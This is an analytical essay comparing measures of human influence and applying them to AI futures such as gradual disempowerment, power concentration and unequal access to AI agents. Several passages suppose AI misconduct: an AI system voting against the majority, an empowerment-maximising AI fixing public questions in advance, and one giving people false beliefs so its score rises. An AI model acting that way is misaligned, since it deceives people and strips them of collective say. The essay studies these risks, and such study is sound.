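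*The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh 2023) defines an agent's social power as the capacity to bring about outcomes with some people's assistance and despite other people's resistance. People can exercise power with others in three ways: by acting jointly on purpose, by coordinating strategically, and by coordinating non-strategically. Strikers who agree to stop work on Monday are acting jointly. A shopkeeper who closes because she expects her neighbours to close is coordinating strategically. Customers who all abandon a firm because each dislikes its products are coordinating non-strategically, since they need not consider one another.

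On this account, Ana still has power in the vote against a system with four votes, because she can win with the help of the other four people despite the system's resistance. Listing this power under her name seems to preserve individualism, but Ben and the other three people have the same power for the same reason. The list would then record five people who can each decide the question, although they have only one decision between them and none of them can make it without the other four.

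Health researchers have noticed a similar tendency in the usual definition of "power with". According to *Power through*, this definition describes people who organise as a group, but still treats power as something that belongs to individuals, who cooperate to increase their own.

The political theorist Steven Klein objects that equal chances of influence are compatible with letting one randomly chosen person decide. Such a lottery would give each of the five people a 0.2 chance of being pivotal, lower than under majority rule. Four people who agreed would still lose whenever the fifth disagreed and won the draw. Klein attributes this result to starting from individuals instead of the social groups and classes they belong to. He writes that the Athenian idea of equality required the poorer majority to rule together.

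### Humanity without a government

The conditions for acting together are much harder for humanity as a whole to meet. Chin and colleagues count a group's inability to "come together" to choose goals as a complete failure of control, in the same category as the group ceasing to exist. A company that can't choose goals can appoint a new board, but humanity has no central authority and no equivalent remedy, and its members have never voted on anything together.

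The United Nations Security Council comes closest, since its resolutions can bind every member state. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. If all fifteen members voted yes or no at random, the Council would pass about 2.6 per cent of proposals. A permanent member's vote would decide the outcome about 5.2 per cent of the time, and any other member's about 0.5 per cent.

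The sociologist James Coleman defined the power of a collectivity to act as the chance that a proposal passes. Under simple majority, this chance stays near one half however many people vote. Kirsch shows that if a rule requires a fixed share of votes above half, the chance falls towards zero very quickly as the group grows. A body of 100 equal members that required two thirds of the votes would pass fewer than one random proposal in 250. Kirsch points to the Council of the European Union, whose capacity to act fell in this way as the EU admitted more members.

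Coleman's figure measures how easily a divided group can act. A united Security Council could pass anything, so the 2.6 per cent reflects the voting rule and the assumption that members disagree at random. States can also act together by treaty without a central authority to compel them. Every member state of the United Nations joined the Montreal Protocol, which has phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

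Chin and colleagues mention the argument that humanity can't lose control of AI because it never had control. Humanity as a whole may likewise never have had collective power. But states, unions, parties and courts have collective power now and could lose it. It can also matter more which groups are still able to act than how much power there is in total. For example, governments might still be able to govern after citizens, the largest group, had lost the power to remove them.

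International decisions raise another problem for individual measures, because most people take part only through delegates. Penrose calculated how much voting power each delegate should have so that every citizen has an equal chance of being pivotal when countries first vote internally and their delegates then vote in an assembly. A voter's chance of being pivotal within a country falls with the square root of its population, so a country with 100 times as many people should have a delegate with 10 times the voting power. Napel notes that the case for this square-root rule depends on whether one accepts that people vote independently. The calculation changes if citizens of the same country tend to vote alike.

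### Private choice without public say

The winner's 1,024 options in Concentration come from ten yes-or-no decisions. Suppose that one concerns the winner's own life and the other nine are public matters, such as taxes, borders and water. If the winner hands the nine public decisions to a majority vote among all ten people, the winner drops to 2 options. The others still have 2 each, because none of them can reliably settle any of the nine matters alone.

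The total falls from 1,042 options to 20, or from 19 bits to 10. Maximin ranks the two situations equally. Under the improvement requirement, replacing the autocrat with a democracy makes things worse, since one person has lost influence and nobody has gained any. The ten people can still make the nine decisions together, but no list of individual options contains them.

Heitzig and Potham would count each voter as having some influence over a shared decision. They average over other people's possible goals, which resembles the random voting assumed in the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. For one yes-or-no question among five voters, each person's capability is about 0.69 for either answer. With their suggested parameter ζ = 2, each voter scores log₂(0.69² + 0.69²), or about −0.08 bits. If an autocrat with unknown wishes decides instead, each subject has a capability of 0.5 for either answer and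 scores −1 bit, so the vote scores higher on this measure.

But a question with a permanently fixed answer scores 0 bits for everyone, slightly more than a vote among five. (Counting the present situation as a goal, as the full measure does, raises all three scores and leaves their order unchanged.) With a million voters, the vote scores −0.998 bits, hardly better than the autocrat's unpredictable decision and far worse than the fixed answer. The vote scores lower because the measure penalises uncertainty, which here comes from other people having a say. An AI system that maximised such scores could therefore have a reason to settle public questions in advance, in ways that people could predict but not alter.

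The loss of public say is even easier to miss when private choice is growing. Suppose the governor who rules the ten people raises each person's private options from 16 to 64, with more jobs, homes and holidays to choose from, while the people in the self-governing country stay at 16. All ten are better off on the list, so maximin and every rule that satisfies the improvement requirement rank the governor's country higher.

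Some people would make that trade. One reason not to is that the governor could later close the border or cancel a profession, though an accurate count of reliable options would already account for that. Even if he could never take anything back, people may want a say in what kind of place their children grow up in, which private choices don't give them, however many they have.

The case is harder if the governor, or an AI system in that position, always does what most people want. In Abizadeh (2025), *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, a mafia godfather gets what he wants without acting because his henchmen anticipate his wishes. Abizadeh argues that this is power, while the philosopher Brian Barry would distinguish people who exercise power from those who merely benefit from what others do. Abizadeh's test for having the power to obtain an outcome is whether it would come about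 if the person favoured it.

This test can apply to the five voters and a system with four votes. If the system always votes with the majority of people, each person's chance of being pivotal goes back up to 0.375, because changing the majority also changes the system's vote. If the system then starts voting independently, the chance drops to 0.0625, even though the rules are the same. A measure taken while the system was following the majority would show no loss. To detect the risk, an observer would have to ask whether people could still get what they want by voting together when the system opposes it.

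### Measuring every group

As an alternative to individualism, Heitzig and Potham suggest defining a group's collective power as its ability to attain goals its members pursue together, and basing the overall score on the power of every group. The nine public decisions in the example would then count, because the ten people together can choose among 2⁹ = 512 combinations, or 9 bits.

Heitzig and Potham don't work out how to calculate the power of groups, and the number of groups is an obstacle. Five people can form 31 groups of one or more, ten people can form 1,023, and 33 people can form more groups than there are people on Earth. For eight billion people, the number of groups has about 2.4 billion digits. They say that even for individuals, exact calculation is infeasible when the model of the world is large, and they leave estimation methods to future work.

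Sampling groups at random would not help much. Most would contain about half the population, chosen without regard to where people live or what they care about, and such groups never act together. The groups that matter are families, firms, unions, parties, movements and states, and somebody would have to choose which ones to include.

Measuring a group's power also requires a model of how the group would behave if it pursued a goal. If the model assumes perfect coordination, banning unions or censoring the press doesn't change the score, because the model treats members as able to organise anyway. If it assumes no coordination, groups add nothing to the influence of their individual members. The score therefore depends mostly on how well members are assumed to communicate, trust each other and organise. These abilities are hard to measure, and an AI system could weaken them without changing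 anyone's formal rights.

A full list of groups would still need an aggregation rule. Counting the groups that can decide a yes-or-no question does not distinguish majority rule from dictatorship, because among five people there are 16 such groups in both cases. Under majority rule, they are all the groups of three or more. Under a dictator, they are all the groups that contain the dictator, so the four other people together cannot decide.

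This suggests a measure that is much easier to calculate, the smallest size at which every group of people can decide the outcome. It is 3 under majority rule and 5 when one of the five people is a dictator. It is 3 when the AI system has no votes, 4 when it has two and 5 when it has four. If the system has six votes, no group of people is large enough. The calculation uses only the formal rules, so it can't show whether people trust each other enough to vote together. It also gives a dictatorship the same score as the system with four votes, although one person makes every decision in the first case and all five people have to agree in the second.

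## How each rule ranks possible futures with advanced AI

People could lose influence as AI improves even if no AI system seizes power. Almost everyone might lose it gradually, which Shared decline roughly models. A small group might direct the AI systems while everyone else loses influence, which Concentration roughly models. AI could also widen most people's choices but leave a minority with fewer than before, which Gain with exclusion roughly models. The total in options, the total in bits, the prioritarian rule and maximin each rank these futures in a different order.

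### The published scenarios

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have mostly served people because they depended on people's work and support. As AI systems become cheaper or better at that work, companies and governments come under pressure to use them instead. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies has less reason to represent its citizens, and companies that profit from automation can spend those profits on changing laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose their influence this way, even if no AI system plans it.

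Shared decline is the closest match, since everyone loses. But each person keeps half their options, so it resembles an early stage of the scenario more than its end. A real decline would probably be uneven, because people who live on wages would lose influence before people who live on investments. Part of the feared loss is also in what citizens can do together through their governments, which a list of individual options leaves out.

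Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, doubts that everyone would lose economic power and expects it to concentrate among humans instead. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that a small fraction will still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition from newly built systems may push those wages down to subsistence, and governments can tax whatever remains.

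*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes how a few people could come to make all the important decisions. They might use AI systems to seize control of a government, become rich enough to bypass it, or weaken other people's ability to understand events and coordinate. In its invented example, the United States government puts AI development under a council of officials and executives. By 2035 the economy has tripled, and one company's AI systems draft most of the council's proposals and evaluate its options. Most citizens have only limited versions of these systems.

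Concentration fits this future fairly well. The winner holds 98 per cent of all options, and Hadshar thinks that a company or country that outgrew the rest of the world for long enough could in theory hold over 99 per cent of resources. However, the ten people in Present start out equal, whereas over 800 million people today live on less than $3 a day, and almost 6 billion live in countries without free and fair elections. Concentration also leaves the nine losers with 2 options each, but citizens of a country whose economy has tripled might have more private choices than before. Hadshar mainly worries that they would have no meaningful say in decisions that shape their lives. If the list of options included only private ones, her scenario could count as a gain for everyone.

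The nearest source for Gain with exclusion is *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether people can get AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks on a user's behalf), how good those agents are and how many each person can run. Having many agents is more like managing a large staff than having a better tool. Agents may also negotiate or bid against one another, so a person with a weak agent could lose to a person with a strong one. If public services come to assume that everyone has an agent, people without one could be at a disadvantage.

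The match is loose because Sharp and colleagues do not predict that a group will lose all choice. They expect broad access to basic agents but continued inequality in the most valuable uses. They also think cheap agents could narrow existing gaps, for example by filling in forms for people on low incomes. Some people may also choose not to use agents.

Whether people without agents lose anything depends on whether the older ways of doing things remain available. If the two excluded people kept their 16 options while the other eight rose to 64, nobody would lose, and none of the four rules would rank that future below Present. The two would fall to a single option only if, say, banks, employers and public offices stopped dealing with people directly. The total also depends on how many people are excluded. With three it would be 42 bits, just above the 40 of Present, and with four it would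 be 36.

### Four rules and four orders

The table shows how each rule ranks the four situations. The number in brackets is how many options each of the ten people would have in an equal distribution that the rule ranks the same as that situation.

| Rule | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total options | Concentration (104.2) | Gain with exclusion (51.4) | Present (16) | Shared decline (8) |
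| Total bits | Gain with exclusion (27.9) | Present (16) | Shared decline (8) | Concentration (3.7) |
| Harmonic mean (prioritarian, ξ = 1) | Present (16) | Shared decline (8) | Gain with exclusion (4.7) | Concentration (2.2) |
| Maximin | Present (16) | Shared decline (8) | Concentration (2) | Gain with exclusion (1) |

The average rule ranks the futures in the same order as the total, since every future has ten people. All four rules agree only that Present is better than Shared decline. Total options and maximin both rank Concentration above Gain with exclusion, but for unrelated reasons. Total options does so because the winner has so many options, and maximin does so because the nine losers still have a choice while the two excluded people do not.

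The bracketed numbers help compare a deep general decline with a concentration of power, which is the most important comparison between the futures of Kulveit and colleagues and those of Davidson and Hadshar. If everyone's options fell from 16 to 3, the result would be worse than Concentration by total bits, since 3 is below 3.7, but better by the harmonic mean or maximin. Halving everyone's options, as in Shared decline, is better than Concentration by all three measures and worse only by total options. A person can therefore consistently fear concentration more than a moderate general decline, and a severe general decline more than concentration.

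### Whether everyone would lose influence

Davidson argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI (AI systems that do not do what people want) or end with power concentrated among humans. He can imagine all humans losing influence even after researchers have solved alignment, but he guesses that this is 10 times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. A commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper also expects power to end up with some humans or with misaligned AI systems. Davidson describes his post as rough notes, so the factor of 10 is his judgement, not an estimate from data.

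Part of this disagreement is about what to call a given future. Davidson reserves the term total human disempowerment for cases in which even the most powerful people have lost influence. By that standard, humanity is not totally disempowered if one person still has 1,024 options. Hadshar speaks of the political disempowerment of "almost all humans", so she looks at how many people have lost political influence. Davidson also finds extreme concentration worrying, and his argument does not commit him to ranking Concentration first.

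The choice of rule determines how much the factual disagreement matters. Suppose the winner in Concentration eventually lost control as well and fell to 2 options like everyone else. The total would drop from 1,042 options to 20, but the harmonic mean would drop only from 2.2 to 2, and maximin would stay at 2. For someone who cares mainly about people with little influence, the two futures are almost equally bad, but preventing them would take different measures. Limits on what a few powerful people can do would help prevent the first, but would do little if those people were themselves losing control.

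Davidson's strongest argument is that the people leading AI development are few enough to reach an agreement. He thinks perhaps dozens of people control the few countries and companies in the lead. Truthful AI advisers would tell these people if they were about to lose control, and he finds it hard to see why they would then compete so fiercely that they all lost.

Defenders of the paper reply that much depends on whom the AI systems serve. A ministry's systems may faithfully serve the ministry and not the minister, who can be in charge in name only. Similarly, the British state collects taxes in the King's name, but he has little say in how the government sets or spends them. If the ministry's systems resist instructions from the minister's successors because those instructions conflict with the ministry's interests, every system may be doing what its developers intended while no person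 has much influence over the result.

They also doubt that ownership would protect people for long. Property rights depend on a state to enforce them, and people who lose their savings can earn them back only if someone will still pay for their work. Davidson thinks human buyers would reward cultural content that is good for them, but his critics answer that whoever produces most of the culture shapes what buyers want.

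The example of kings supports the defenders' case less than they suggest. Another participant in the debate pointed out that Charles I was beheaded, a revolution removed James II, and later British monarchs gave up powers with these precedents in mind. This history looks more like a takeover backed by force than a slow loss of power that nobody noticed. The distinction between serving an institution and serving the people who run it still holds, but it doesn't explain why those people would fail to change the systems in time.

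Davidson tries to give this explanation himself. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. In this scenario, customers prefer AI systems that flatter them, so companies stop offering ones that give unwelcome warnings. People who have handed over decisions adopt beliefs that justify doing so, and governments cannot verify one another's promises. He finds the scenario more convincing than he expected, but still thinks it is unlikely to happen on the scale that total disempowerment would require.

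Much of the factual dispute is about who can redirect the AI systems. If each person has a system that reliably works for them, most people's options grow, as in Gain with exclusion. If the systems answer to a few owners or officials, the outcome looks like Concentration. If they serve organisations that nobody can redirect, everyone loses. Davidson argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase people's effective control, and he may well be right if each person has their own reliable system.

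### Comparing situations without choosing a rule

Some situations can be compared without choosing among the rules. One test, which economists call generalised Lorenz dominance, orders the people in each situation from least to most influential, then adds up the influence of the least influential person, the two least influential people, and so on. If one situation's running total is never lower than another's and is higher at least once, it ranks above the other. If each is higher at some point, the test gives no answer.

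The table shows the running sums in bits.

| Situation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 36 | 40 |
| Shared decline | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 27 | 30 |
| Concentration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 19 |
| Gain with exclusion | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 | 48 |

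Present is ahead of Shared decline in every column, and both are ahead of Concentration in every column, so the test ranks three of the six pairs. It can't rank the other three, which all include Gain with exclusion. That future starts with the lowest sums because two people are excluded, but it later overtakes each of the others. Its sum for the six least influential people is 24, the same as Present's, and its sums are higher than Present's from the seventh person on.

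When influence is counted in options, the test shows only that Present is better than Shared decline. It can't rank Present against Concentration because Present has the higher total for the nine people other than the winner (144 to 18), but Concentration has the higher total once the winner is included (1,042 to 160). It can't rank Shared decline against Concentration either, because Shared decline leads 72 to 18 for nine people but trails 80 to 1,042 for all ten.

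The test works because the situation it ranks higher can always be reached from the other by moving influence to less influential people and adding some more. Anyone who accepts anonymity, improvement and the transfer principle must agree that this situation is better. When influence is measured in bits, Heitzig and Potham's formula satisfies all three principles for every value of ξ, so changing ξ never alters the order of Present, Shared decline and Concentration. Maximin and total bits never contradict the test, although they can rank the two situations equally.

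A supporter of total options can still reject the two extra results in bits, because moving a bit from a more influential person to a less influential one can reduce the total number of options. The test in options is therefore stricter, but its results are more widely acceptable, because any situation that comes out ahead in options also comes out ahead in bits.

The test would rank the two futures if the eight people in Gain with exclusion had 32 options each instead of 64. The total would then be 40 bits, the same as in Present, and Present would never be behind, so anyone who accepts the transfer principle in bits would have to prefer Present. For Gain with exclusion to come out ahead, the least influential person would need at least the 16 options they have in Present, however much the other eight gained.

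This asymmetry keeps the test from readily endorsing reforms that harm anyone at the very bottom, but it gives such a person less power over the ranking than maximin does. Maximin ranks the reform as worse because of their loss, whereas the test may leave it undecided, and anyone who wants an answer then has to say how much the excluded people's losses count.

### When relative decline harms people

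Some critics of the worry about gradual disempowerment argue that a group can lose relative power without any of its members being worse off. They point to the Industrial Revolution, when aristocrats lost influence but could still live as well as before because total wealth was growing. Most other people gained. Humans might likewise own a shrinking share of a much larger economy and trade peacefully with AI systems that have different goals.

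Suppose one aristocrat has 64 options and nine commoners have 2 each. If every commoner rises to 16 and the aristocrat keeps 64, the aristocrat's share of all options falls from 78 per cent to 31 per cent, but nobody loses any options. The improvement requirement ranks the second situation higher.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, uses the same history as a warning. The English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings went from absolute rulers to figureheads. He implies that if people with so many advantages could not keep their position, ordinary people may not keep theirs when AI creates the next great source of wealth.

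The two uses of the example are compatible because one concerns welfare and the other control. An aristocrat can keep a comfortable house while losing the ability to decide how the country develops. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, and the difference gives more reason for worry. Newly rich industrialists wanted courts and property rights for themselves, so the laws that protected them protected the aristocrats too. AI systems, or the organisations that run them, may not have the same reason to maintain laws that protect humans.

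Humans' share of capital can fall sharply even while the amount they own grows. If humans own 80 per cent of all capital and it grows by 3 per cent a year, while AI systems own 20 per cent and it grows by 8 per cent, the human share falls to about 27 per cent after 50 years, although human capital has more than quadrupled. Davidson questions the assumption that AI systems would own capital at all, because he sees no competitive reason for them to own it instead of investing it for human owners.

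The human owners in this example may still lose options if they have to bid against AI systems for scarce goods such as land. If their wealth quadruples but land becomes 10 times as expensive, they can buy less of it. Relative decline also matters directly in shared decisions, because a voter who keeps one vote while an AI system acquires four has a much smaller chance of changing the result. The critics' objection is therefore strong for private choices whose price does not depend on other people's wealth, but weak for politics and scarce goods.

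Heitzig and Potham raise a related concern about their own proposal. An AI system that does research for people might make discoveries that only it can understand, so its power would grow more than theirs. They call it debatable whether this is a problem if people's power is growing too. Their formula leaves out the AI system's power except where it affects what people can do, so it would measure only the growth in people's power.

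Some of the critics suggest that the interests of some AI systems may matter morally. If they do, anonymity would be a reason to include those systems in the list, and a fall in human influence could count as an improvement overall. People who reject this would include only humans. A measure of human empowerment can also include only humans without settling the question, but it then cannot show by itself whether the world as a whole is better.

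### What proposed indicators can detect

Davidson suggests leaving much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, because it would happen slowly enough for people to understand it better and respond. This approach depends on somebody noticing in time that people are losing influence, and on indicators that can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

The AI share of gross domestic product, which Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking, does not measure how widely income from AI is shared. Suppose a country's output is 100, of which 60 pays wages and 40 goes to owners of capital. AI systems then take over all the work, and the 60 goes to whoever owns them. The AI share is 60 per cent, and would give the same warning, whether three people own the systems or a public fund pays every citizen an equal dividend. Davidson proposes something like the second arrangement, in which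 the state would tax AI, give everyone money to invest and let them withdraw only the interest.

Their other indicators have the same limit. For example, the share of widely consumed content that people create would be the same whether a million people or one studio made it. These figures are useful as early signs of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but they cannot show which people gain and which lose, and were not meant to.

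Sienicki and Sienicki's single agency score, which runs from 0 to 1, could in principle account for distribution, but two people could apply it to the same facts and get opposite results. One might divide average bits by 10, since the winner's 10 bits are the most anyone has in the example. Another might use the share of people with at least 8 options.

| Situation | Average bits divided by 10 | Share of people with at least 8 options |
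|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| Concentration | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| Shared decline | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Gain with exclusion | 0.48 | 0.8 |

The first score rises from Present to Gain with exclusion, while the second falls. The second also stays the same from Present to Shared decline. Readers could learn very little from a published score of 0.4 without knowing how it was calculated.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have now from how likely they are to avoid losing it permanently, and any indicator should keep the two separate. The winner in Concentration might be a president with two years left in office or a ruler whom nobody can remove. The list of options on the day of the survey might be the same in both cases, unless it covered a long enough period. Hadshar expects the second case to become more likely as power concentrates, because the people who hold power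 would use AI to entrench themselves.

Sienicki and Sienicki also propose the concept of a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control. They treat human control as the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions, so the gap can be narrow even if a few people do all the controlling. They acknowledge that neither side of the gap has an agreed measure.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies what it calls situational disempowerment in individuals' use of AI language models, which it distinguishes from deferring to the model. It treats situational disempowerment as less permanent, structural and pervasive than the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The two could connect if teams of people and AI systems did work that departed from human values but outcompeted people working alone. Data on individual users shows how particular people use AI, which national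 shares cannot show, but a count of conversations would not measure how many options each user has left. It would also leave out people who lose their jobs to AI without ever using it.

### Data for a better measure

For a better measure, researchers would need to follow the same individuals over time and find out which important outcomes each could reliably bring about, such as leaving an employer, moving house, getting medical care or challenging an official decision. Asking people what they think they could do is cheaper than checking, but records of what happened to those who tried are better evidence. Researchers in different countries would need to use the same list of outcomes, at the same level of detail.

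The categories of Sharp and colleagues are a good starting point for measuring people's use of AI agents. A count of subscriptions would show who has an agent, but not whether the agent can connect to the bank or the tax office, how reliable it is, or how many other agents the same person runs. Researchers would also have to find out whether people without an agent can still do the same things in other ways.

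Dependence on AI needs a separate measurement. Suppose the eight people who have 64 options in Gain with exclusion all rely on one company's agents and have forgotten how to do much without them. If the company withdrew the service and left them with 4 options each, the total would fall from 48 bits to 16, lower than in Concentration. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI system could assume it has a small chance of starting to act at random, or even of starting to minimise people's power. Researchers could likewise record what each person could still do if their agent stopped working.

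The rules also differ in which people the data must cover. The total options rule depends almost entirely on the most influential people, whom ordinary surveys rarely reach. In a country of 50 million where 500 people hold most of the influence, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1 per cent chance of including one of them. Anyone who uses this rule therefore needs records of ownership, public office and control over AI systems.

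Maximin and the harmonic mean depend on data about the least influential people. An online survey would probably miss the two excluded people in Gain with exclusion. The data would then show 64 options for everyone, which every rule ranks above Present. Finding such people requires visiting homes, prisons, care institutions and places without internet access. The running-sum test needs accurate data on both the least and the most influential people, because an error about the least influential person affects every sum, and an error about the most influential person can reverse the comparison of the final sums.

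Finally, somebody independent of the AI systems has to check the answers. Heitzig and Potham expect that a system following their formula might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if accurate beliefs would make their goals harder to reach. The score would then rise, and people might also feel more in control, while they were wrong about the people around them.
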